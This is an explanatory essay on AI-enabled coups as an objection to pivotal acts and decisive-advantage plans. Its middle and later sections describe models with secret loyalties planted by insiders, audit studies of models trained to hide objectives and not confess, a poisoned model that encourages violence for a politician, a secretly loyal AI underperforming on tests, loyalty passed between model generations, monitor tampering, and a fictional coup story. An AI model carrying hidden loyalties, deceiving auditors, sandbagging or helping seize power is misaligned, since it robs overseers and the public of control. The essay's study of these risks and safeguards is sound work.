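# AI-enabled coups as an objection to pivotal acts and decisive-advantage plans

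## What are pivotal acts and plans for a decisive AI advantage?

In some plans for surviving advanced AI, one laboratory, state or alliance pulls far ahead of everyone else and uses its lead to stop others from building dangerous systems. Critics object that such a lead gives very few people enormous power. Three researchers at the organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. The dispute is about whether a plan to stop dangerous AI systems can avoid leading to such a seizure of power.

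The first danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at planning and engineering, it could lead to AI systems seizing control for themselves. One careless developer might be enough to cause this, even if nobody wants it. So even if one laboratory learns to build such systems safely, the danger remains while others can still build them unsafely.

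### Pivotal acts

One proposed answer is a single large action that permanently changes the situation. This is usually called a "pivotal act", a term from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The article reserves the term for actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later".

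The billion-year criterion is meant to exclude modest improvements. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not count, and neither would curing cancer. Arbital lists a unified world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies only as a borderline case, so the term has never simply meant world domination.

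The word "pivotal" once covered every event of that size, including catastrophes. Researchers then noticed that they had no precise way to talk about the actions that would secure a win, and by late 2021, according to Arbital, they were using the word only for good events. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) dates the write-up to 2015 and the term's wider spread to MIRI's publication of a series of conversations in 2021. It says that many people picked up the phrase from context and now misapply it to anything that delays advanced AI by a few years. A reply under the post says a delay can qualify if someone also has a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting win.

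The case for needing such an act at all appears early in one of those conversations, which Ngo and Yudkowsky held in writing in September 2021 (Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Yudkowsky). It concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. In outline:

1. Even if the social side goes as well as it can, there will be a period of only three months to two years in which very few actors have AGI.
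2. After that, too many actors will have it, and any of them could destroy the world by turning up the system's intelligence.
3. The first actors therefore have to do something with their AGI that stops this from happening. If people could do it without superintelligence they could do it today, and Yudkowsky knows of no such act.
4. An AI strong enough for the job is also strong enough to kill everyone if its builders get it wrong. They should pick the least dangerous task that suffices, the one that is easiest to align.

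Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power a sufficient act needs and roughly how far outside acceptable politics it would fall. He does not propose doing it, because building nanosystems that can cope with the complexity of the outside world would take a great deal of alignment work. He has an easier act in mind, which he does not name.

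Melting the chips would also require a period of enforcement, which matters for any worry about power. As a commenter on a later post by Johannes Mayer pointed out, melting them once would achieve little because people would make more. The system would have to keep melting them until something better was in place, and it would have to win governments over or resist their attempts to shut it down.

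The second example, from Arbital, is to upload human researchers rather than interfere with the world's chips. Suppose developers have a limited AI that can build nanotechnology but cannot model human minds in any detail. They tell it to make a device that scans brains and runs them fast with as little error as possible, then use the device to upload fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher then gets about 27 years of thinking time per calendar day, and Yudkowsky's two-year window becomes 20,000 years. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the upload does not save the world by itself, but Arbital counts it as pivotal because it removes the time pressure.

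Ngo suggested having the AI itself, rather than humans, make faster progress on alignment. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous than nanotechnology, since an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo called the disagreement a crux. He thought that systems trained to understand the world and answer questions could get well past human level without acquiring the drive to act on it. If he is right, step 4 is much weaker, because AI could provide useful help before it had lethal capabilities. Step 2 would still partly hold, because a method for building AI safely doesn't protect anyone from a developer who doesn't use it.

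Others who share the fear of misalignment reject the frame. One critic, in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, compares AI with a nuclear power station. A heroic intervention can occasionally save a reactor, but most of its safety comes from layers of defence that keep small failures from spreading. Rob Bensinger answers there that AGI is a new kind of event, and that general rules about heroism give no warning when the exception arrives. (Andrew Critch and Nate Soares have argued over pivotal acts at greater length, on opposite sides.)

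### Does a pivotal act require taking power?

*Pivotal Acts might Not Be What You Think they are* (Mayer, 2023) argues that a pivotal act doesn't have to involve using AGI to take over the world, although many readers assume it does. It gives the hypothetical example of an article so clear and engaging that everyone who might build AGI reads it, and so good that none of them could afterwards build a misaligned system by accident. Publishing this article would be a pivotal act, but its author would need only an internet connection and no authority over anyone. The control that keeps the world safe would be spread among the readers.

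The example separates the two ideas, but it may offer little comfort, because nobody knows how to write the article and it works only if no reader wants to build a dangerous system on purpose. Mayer accepts that condition in the comments, and adds that the article might also help by building support for effective regulation. He also thinks the example is exceptional. Preventing misaligned AGI means keeping the world in a state where it cannot arise, and in his view that takes a lot of control, whether the controller is an AI or a powerful global regulator. His own variant of the upload, a single person running a million times faster than normal, could probably gain enough control directly. When asked about the risk of choosing the wrong person, Mayer answered that there were fewer than ten people he would be really confident in uploading.

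### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other assets would be enough to overpower all rivals and completely dominate the world.

A decisive advantage is defined by what its holder could do, while a pivotal act is something done, defined by its effect on humanity's prospects. A laboratory could hold a decisive advantage and never use it, and Mayer's author could transform humanity's chances without having one. An act that consists of stopping unwilling rivals, as in the GPU example, involves both, because someone needs the means to overrule them. A decisive-advantage plan is any plan in which one laboratory, state or alliance gains a decisive advantage and uses it to make the world safe.

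Yudkowsky refers only to "actors" in his argument, and the first of them could be a private company. Most of the plans that have reached politicians put a state or group of states in that position, partly on the grounds that an autocracy will lead if the democracies do not. His argument does not need that additional reason.

### The case for an American or allied lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* starts with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of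 one to three years, or possibly only months, would give an advantage as lopsided as the coalition's.

Aschenbrenner thinks this would hold even against nuclear powers, since better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable submarines and missile launchers. The Iraq example is weak evidence for that claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and a first strike on a country that does have them must work almost perfectly. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of the science or how much friction would slow it down, but he does not think his conclusion depends on godlike advances.

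Aschenbrenner gives two reasons for wanting the lead. The first is fear of what a dictator would do with superintelligence. Robotic soldiers and police could obey a single leader perfectly, which would end the risk of coups and popular revolts and might make the regime permanent. The second is safety. American developers with only a two-month lead over China would rush through the most dangerous period, while a two-year lead would give them time to pause for six months or move computing power into alignment research. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty between near-equals fanciful, because either side could gain everything by breaking out of it. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. China would accept non-proliferation and safety rules in exchange for non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

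A later chapter, *The Project*, describes who would hold the lead. Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories will merge into it more or less voluntarily, perhaps through contracts like those between the Pentagon and Boeing, and the core researchers will move to a secure site. Later writers call this a centralised project, meaning that one organisation, usually under a government, does all of a country's most advanced AI development. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly making a forecast, not a recommendation, but he also calls the project the only sane option, partly because of the risk of coups. If private companies build superintelligence, he writes, individual chief executives could plausibly overthrow the US government, and they would not need their employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced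 most of them. He trusts the state more because courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, these democracies would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear advantage by securing the supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from autocracies. The coalition would then use AI for "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering AI's benefits to states that gave up competing. AI would also help defeat censorship inside autocracies, which Amodei hopes would democratise them. This goes further than Aschenbrenner's deal,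 which promises China non-interference. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that Amodei and the RAND Corporation call the strategy an "entente" while others privately say "hegemony", and argues that it would damage American security regardless of its ethics.

The third proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would have the defence secretary give AI supplies a top-priority rating. The commission reasoned that the first country to secure a lead in the key technologies will tip the balance of power, and it found that the United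 States was already ahead in AI models.

The two specific measures under that recommendation concern money and speed, not misalignment or who would command the finished system. This was a plan for winning a race, and it didn't explain how the winner would make the world safe. It still belongs with the other two because it would create the same kind of lead.

### Which of these still have advocates in 2026

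Amodei still favors democratic strength, but with limits. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks whether any existing political system is mature enough for the power it is about to receive. According to The Decoder, the essay's central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder also mentions a worry about too few "fingers on the button". A hostile article in Current Affairs argues that Amodei still supports the entente, and objects that it would hand this power to the American military under a president whom the magazine regards as an imperialist.

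The commission has shifted its emphasis. In February 2025, Axios reported that it still wanted a Manhattan-style project. By that November, according to Lokmat Times, its first recommendation was a new agency for export controls and sanctions, and a classified annex contained another recommendation on the technology race, including AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but warns that China is collecting industrial data by deploying AI across its factories, and could build an advantage there even if American controls on training chips succeed. If so, reaching AGI first would be less decisive than the 2024 report assumed.

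The date Aschenbrenner gave for the government project has not yet arrived. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than its political ones, which have mostly failed to come true or been contradicted by events. For example, Washington has loosened chip export controls, where Aschenbrenner expected a security clampdown. Supporters and opponents still take the idea of a centralised project seriously. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven safety features for it. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks came out against a Manhattan Project for AGI, as Nusca (2025) reported in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale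 AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, so the opposition included people who don't want AI development to stop.

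## How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Aschenbrenner suggested that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without any employee's help. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop that idea at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power over a country, by one person or a small group, that advanced AI makes possible.

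Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out policies and workers have to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, two of Richard Nixon's senior law officers resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because of widespread discontent. If AI systems could do all of these people's jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need anyone's consent.

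Davidson and his co-authors describe AI that would outperform the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI of April 2025. Most of their case is reasoning and invented scenarios, although experiments now bear on some of the steps.

### How large could an AI workforce be?

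Forethought calculates that by 2030 one AI company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the 1,800 or so that an average American works, so the company would have the equivalent of about 5 to 50 billion workers.

This assumes that the AI needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, and that it thinks at human speed. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. The estimates behind the calculation run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and Forethought's full range for the workforce is just as wide, from 5 million to 50 billion. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers and developers, so one company's AI workforce would be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times that size. Even 5 million would be a lot if they all worked on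 weapons or political strategy.

With a fixed supply of chips, a company has to choose between running many copies at human speed and running fewer copies faster, so faster thinking would not multiply these numbers. The calculation also leaves out physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production, but no robot can yet do everything a soldier does.

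### Singular loyalties

AI systems have a singular loyalty when they are openly built to obey one leader or a small group. Forethought expects pressure against this, especially in the army and the civil service, where many people will want systems that follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems even if they aren't planning a coup, and they already have the authority to ask for them.

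In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists on being able to command them. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but everyone is in a hurry and nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

Heads of state, generals and chief executives could all exploit a loyalty of this kind. Doing so requires AI that can fully replace people, and institutions that have already replaced them with it. It may not require anyone to break the law. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow developers to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions, whereas human US soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution.

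Better rules would help, but they are hard to write. Leaders have legitimate authority, and a system that refuses too readily is not much use to them. If a president and a court disagree about what is legal, it isn't obvious whom the system should obey. The people giving the orders could also lie to it about recent events.

### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty when it is disposed to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy and thinks an executive at a leading developer is the most likely person to plant a secret loyalty. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates nation states highest for technical skill, but insiders have legitimate access to the training infrastructure and data.

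A coup would need a model that could recognise opportunities to help whoever it secretly serves and decide for itself how to act on them. An ordinary backdoor only makes a model give a fixed response to a fixed trigger. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* has separate scales for how widely the loyalty activates and how freely the model chooses its actions. Researchers have built models with narrow secret loyalties, but whether current methods could produce a broad one is an open question. The closest thing to a real case is a mild one from July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

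Auditors could look for a hidden loyalty before anyone relies on a model. Researchers test how well such audits work by hiding something in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to secretly pursue high scores from its training process and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that tools that read the model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. This was encouraging for auditors, although the objective had nothing to do with loyalty to a person.

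Lamerton and Roger then built the first models with a narrow loyalty of that kind, using three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. When a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, the models encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% of test conversations about a different politician.

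Auditors who could only query these models did badly. Using five standard techniques, they failed in every attempt to find the loyalty, even when they knew what activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time on one of the models and less on the rest. Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 sampled conversations from each training set. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven it rated most worrying were poisoned. When only about 3% were poisoned, one of the three it rated most worrying was. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Two harder problems are that innocent-looking data can also carry traits into a model and that an executive who plants a loyalty may control who sees the data.

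In a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if at least one was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best additional tool. On the hardest models the average was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. But all 14 behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a disposition that develops more diffusely.

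Auditors therefore can't count on finding a secret loyalty, especially from outside the company. But the loyalties they have missed so far are much too narrow for a coup.

### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. It could be dangerous even before any army or government has automated itself, because those people could use AI to plan, hack or design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable.

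Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink. The cost of training the best models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest. A government could also merge the developers into one project. Forethought also cites evidence against this expectation. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance was also falling threefold a year, so poorer groups could often catch up within a year or two.

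Access could narrow inside each company as well. Employees can currently use models with few safety restrictions, but companies will probably limit this as the models become more dangerous. A chief executive could demand an exemption, and a head of state could demand access on grounds of national security. Once AI does the research, most human researchers will no longer need access and may lose their jobs.

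Part of this had happened by late 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only because of safety concerns. Forethought also gave safety as the reason it expected developers to hold back their most powerful capabilities.

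That shows a gap between the companies and everyone else, but not that a few executives have the models to themselves. Mills had more than two dozen sources, so plenty of people still know about these models and are willing to talk, though automation would replace people like them.

The same sources describe models that are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, but a plotter needs an AI that obeys. Forethought agrees that obvious misalignment would put plotters off, but thinks an AI that only pretended to be obedient could still fool one. The coup might then succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

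### How open obedience could produce hidden loyalty

The most important interaction between these risks runs from singular loyalties to secret ones. Forethought describes roughly this sequence:

1. A developer replaces its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reject these as bad for productivity.
2. The chief executive tells the systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. This may be unethical without being illegal, so they comply, and no human engineer has to know.
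3. Each generation helps to design the next and passes the loyalty on.
4. The army acquires systems that descend from these. Its tests come too late, because AI systems inside the company are already loyal to the executive and can put great effort into passing them.

Step 2 matters most because a chief executive today would need skilled people to do this work and keep quiet about it. With obedient AI, a single instruction might be enough. Nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence, but step 3 has some experimental support. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work in which behavioural traits passed into models through training data even after filtering. That falls far short of preserving a loyalty over many generations while people check for it. A separate AI monitor could watch for suspicious instructions, but someone with access to the training process could tamper with the monitor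 too. In one experiment, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to obtain. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army and whether those systems were loyal enough for a coup. An executive with the best research AI could use it to hide a loyalty in a model so well that nobody else could detect it. Loyal AI can in turn help keep access exclusive. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to conceal how powerful it was, and replacing human staff with obedient AI would leave only the leaders with access.

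### The military and political routes

Davidson told AXRP that there are two main types of coup. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes power suddenly. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Mature democracies have been robust against military coups but noticeably less so against executive coups.

On the military route, a plotter could gain control of automated forces by making them loyal to him, openly or secretly, or by hacking them. AI could also develop new weapons for him outside the regular army. Davidson thinks that controlling a minority of the forces could be enough. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups by what soldiers expect of each other. Nobody wants to fight their own side, so most soldiers go along with whoever seems to be winning. In an automated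 army, Davidson says, 10% of the systems might suffice if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That condition is demanding because machines will stand by only if their design leads them to, whereas human soldiers hesitate when they don't know what their comrades will do.

The political route does not require robots. A leader with much better AI than the courts and the opposition have could use it to plan strategy, produce propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution. AI officials could then carry out surveillance and censorship that human officials might resist. Because executive coups already happen without AI, this route requires fewer new assumptions than the military one. It is uncertain how much AI would help, and Forethought admits that it isn't clear how far AI will surpass people at political strategy.

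### Would plotters still depend on other people?

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier agree that subordinates limit what a ruler can do, but they doubt that AI will free rulers from them. Gunitsky summarises their case in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Autocrats have usually had to choose between competent subordinates and loyal ones, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. AI could remove this dilemma by monitoring or replacing subordinates. But the ruler would still need engineers to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and couldn't judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up auctioning the empire. The engineers could alter what the ruler sees, or delay a warning while a rival acted.

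Gunitsky's examples suggest that these people have bargaining power. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Ordinary officials can resist too. A Chinese monitoring system flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to scrap it in 2019 under pressure from bureaucrats.

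The objection holds only as long as AI systems need people to maintain them. Gunitsky expects rulers to need engineers "for the foreseeable future", but he also mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced that the systems will soon be fully autonomous. Forethought's most worrying scenarios start once they are. Until then, a president who wants an obedient AI army has to trust the people who build it. This protects the public from the president more than it protects either of them from the engineers, who could secretly influence the president's systems. The effect would be much like a secret loyalty. A chief executive who employs the engineers is in a stronger position than the president, as long as the engineers don't refuse to help.

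Gunitsky also points out that most autocracies will have to rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A Gulf monarchy has to worry about losing access this way, but the US government, which issued the order, has much less reason to. Most plans for a decisive lead would give that lead to the US government.

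Jake Steckler (2026) raises a more practical objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He is writing about rogue AI, but much of what he says about armies also applies to human plotters. As a company commander in the US military, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid, because people operate the equipment and most of it is offline. The military is also slow to replace equipment, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. If he is right, an automated army that someone could capture is a long way off, and in the meantime soldiers can still refuse orders. His warning about scenarios that require many unlikely events also applies to the four steps above.

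Other parts of Steckler's argument are weaker when the plotters are human. He points out that a rogue AI would have to want to seize power, but a human plotter already does. A rogue AI would also have to trick or frighten commanders into standing down, whereas a president already has the authority to give them orders. A president can also push for the automation that Steckler expects to be slow, although buying the equipment would still take years. The obstacles he describes matter least in an executive coup, because the leader is already in office and mostly needs the army not to intervene.

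## Why would a decisive lead make a coup more likely, and could safeguards prevent one?

Forethought's paper on coups doesn't mention pivotal acts. It warns against a centralised project, the kind of project that Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission had in mind. An objection to decisive-advantage plans in general needs some steps that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar did not write down. In outline:

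1. To stop rivals who don't want to stop, a laboratory or state needs AI that can overpower or disable them. (This follows from the definition of such a plan. Forethought doesn't say it.)
2. AI that can do this to rivals could also help someone overpower the government at home. (Forethought says that superhuman weapons design, hacking and strategy would enable a coup. Applying this to AI built for use against rivals is an inference.)
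3. If the lead is large, nobody outside the project has AI good enough to audit its systems or resist them. (Forethought says this about a centralised project.)
4. If developers can control AI, they can make it serve one person or a few people. (Forethought says this too.)
5. So a plan that succeeds technically also creates the means for a coup. (This is an inference.)

The argument doesn't show that anyone would use those means. But Forethought suspects that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if it happened to be easy. If so, creating the means matters a great deal. A lead also raises the stakes, because whoever takes over a country that dominates all others could end up controlling the rest of the world.

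The objection doesn't apply to pivotal acts that overpower nobody, such as Mayer's imaginary article. It also wouldn't apply to a published method for aligning AI, provided that the AI used to find it wasn't capable of a coup.

Uploading fifty researchers is a harder case for the objection. It wouldn't disable any rivals, and an AI that can't model human minds would probably be a poor political strategist. But that AI could still design nanotechnology, and whoever ran the uploads would have a team of experts who think far faster than anyone else.

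The objection applies fully to melting the world's GPUs. Even if the developer's own chips melted too, leaving nobody with an AI workforce, someone would still command machines that could destroy equipment anywhere and that governments couldn't stop.

### The case against a single project

Forethought's first reason for opposing a single project is that nobody could verify the loyalties of its AI systems. The project would know far more than anyone else about planting and detecting hidden loyalties, so outsiders couldn't check its work. It could check its own systems, but the AI systems doing the checking might share the same hidden loyalty. If there were several projects of similar strength, one developer's systems could monitor another's.

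A single project would also make exclusive access more likely. Fewer developers would have powerful AI of their own, and without competitors the project would have little commercial reason to share its best systems. Finally, the army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

Forethought combines these dangers in a fictional story about "Project Prometheus". In 2030 the US government merges all frontier AI development into one project to build superintelligence and use it to protect national security. Its director, Dr Nathan Reeves, has very broad authority. Once the AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him.

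Reeves then fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect the loyalty, and soon the army has drones, tanks and communication networks that serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

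Reeves plants the loyalty because he distrusts the people who would otherwise control the technology. He apparently doesn't set out to seize power. Someone who believed that only a pivotal act could save humanity would have an even stronger motive to plant such a loyalty.

The story depends on a government that puts one man in charge, lets him replace his staff and then equips its army solely through his project. A government could decide differently at each point. Steckler's account of how slowly the military replaces equipment also suggests the robots would take longer to arrive than the story implies.

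### Is a laboratory's lead safer than a state's?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a private laboratory could become this powerful. The top companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability. The police and the army might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

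The company could sell systems loyal to its chief executive. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra thinks this depends heavily on how fast AI progress accelerates, which nobody knows.

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which they present as unfinished work, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if progress were fast enough. They think a company is less likely to do this than a state, because the company's own government would start with far more military power, could monitor the company and could take it over by force. The June export order on Anthropic's models showed some of the power a government has over a company.

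A government's project has no such superior at home. Foreign states might restrain it by threatening war or withholding components for making chips. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a government-led project to a private one. Corporate boards were never meant to control political power, and a chief executive with superintelligence could outwit or ignore the board. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that the government would eventually intervene in a private project, and would do so hastily.

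They would prefer a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and an agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain, so its members would have to do more to restrain each other.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 forecast by nonplus (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, also treats heads of government as the greater danger. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

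These figures are largely judgment, since nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. The ranges given are wide. The piece also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it isn't independent support for Forethought's view.

In one of the two largest routes in the forecast, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which Aschenbrenner wants to prevent. In the other, a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company, and an American lead could make that easier. The 23% is an overall figure, so we can't infer from it whether pursuing such a lead would raise or lower the risk.

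### Is any developer pulling away?

Public models show no sign of a decisive lead. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead was equal to roughly four months of progress. But less than a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, also reports a tie on this index, but puts Astra three points behind on a separate index from Artificial Analysis.

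The gap looks larger on some practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch graded the models by hand on tasks from its own research, and Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable. That gap is still far smaller than the advantage Reeves has. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's and OpenAI's much stronger unreleased models, which matter more for a coup.

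Even if the race is close today, one company could gain a large lead later, as in Cotra's scenario, which begins with companies only months apart. But *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some reasons why the leader might not pull far ahead. Rapid self-improvement might stall, letting others catch up. Or developers might come to rely less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computation when they answer, so more companies could afford to compete.

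### Could safeguards prevent a coup?

Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The army could give each officer command of only a small group of systems, or require several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Forethought also recommends that the army buy from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, so that no single developer can subvert all the army's systems.

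Splitting the contracts for an automated army among several suppliers gives less protection if a small force is enough for a coup. Davidson suggested that 10% of the army might suffice if the other 90% did nothing, and each of five equal suppliers would have built 20%. Splitting the contracts is therefore not enough unless the remaining machines are designed to resist a coup, and machines that may act against their own side create other risks.

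Audits for secret loyalties have not been reliable so far, particularly when the auditors can only question a model. Forethought proposes giving auditors the training data, the code and its history, and access to the model's internal workings. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty planted during training.

Government policy only recently began to require outside checks. In September, AI companies signed a commitment at the White House. James Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticised it for leaving audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outside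 auditors are an improvement, but they still need enough access to find a loyalty that an executive wants to hide.

Sharing access is harder to reconcile with a decisive lead. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would stop a company from keeping its best AI to itself, but it would also give rivals access to the AI that a decisive-advantage plan relies on to stay ahead. Some models may also be too dangerous to sell.

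Forethought's proposal is more selective about who gets access. AI that can do AI research would go to employees and auditors, and hacking tools would go first to the people defending critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee military research, and most people could use AI for strategic advice. A state could do much of this without giving up its lead over foreign rivals if the people with access kept the models secure.

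Legislators could use such access to oversee the project, and Forethought wants members of all major parties to have it. But in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar doubts that checks and balances developed over centuries "to work at human speeds" will still work when AI moves much faster.

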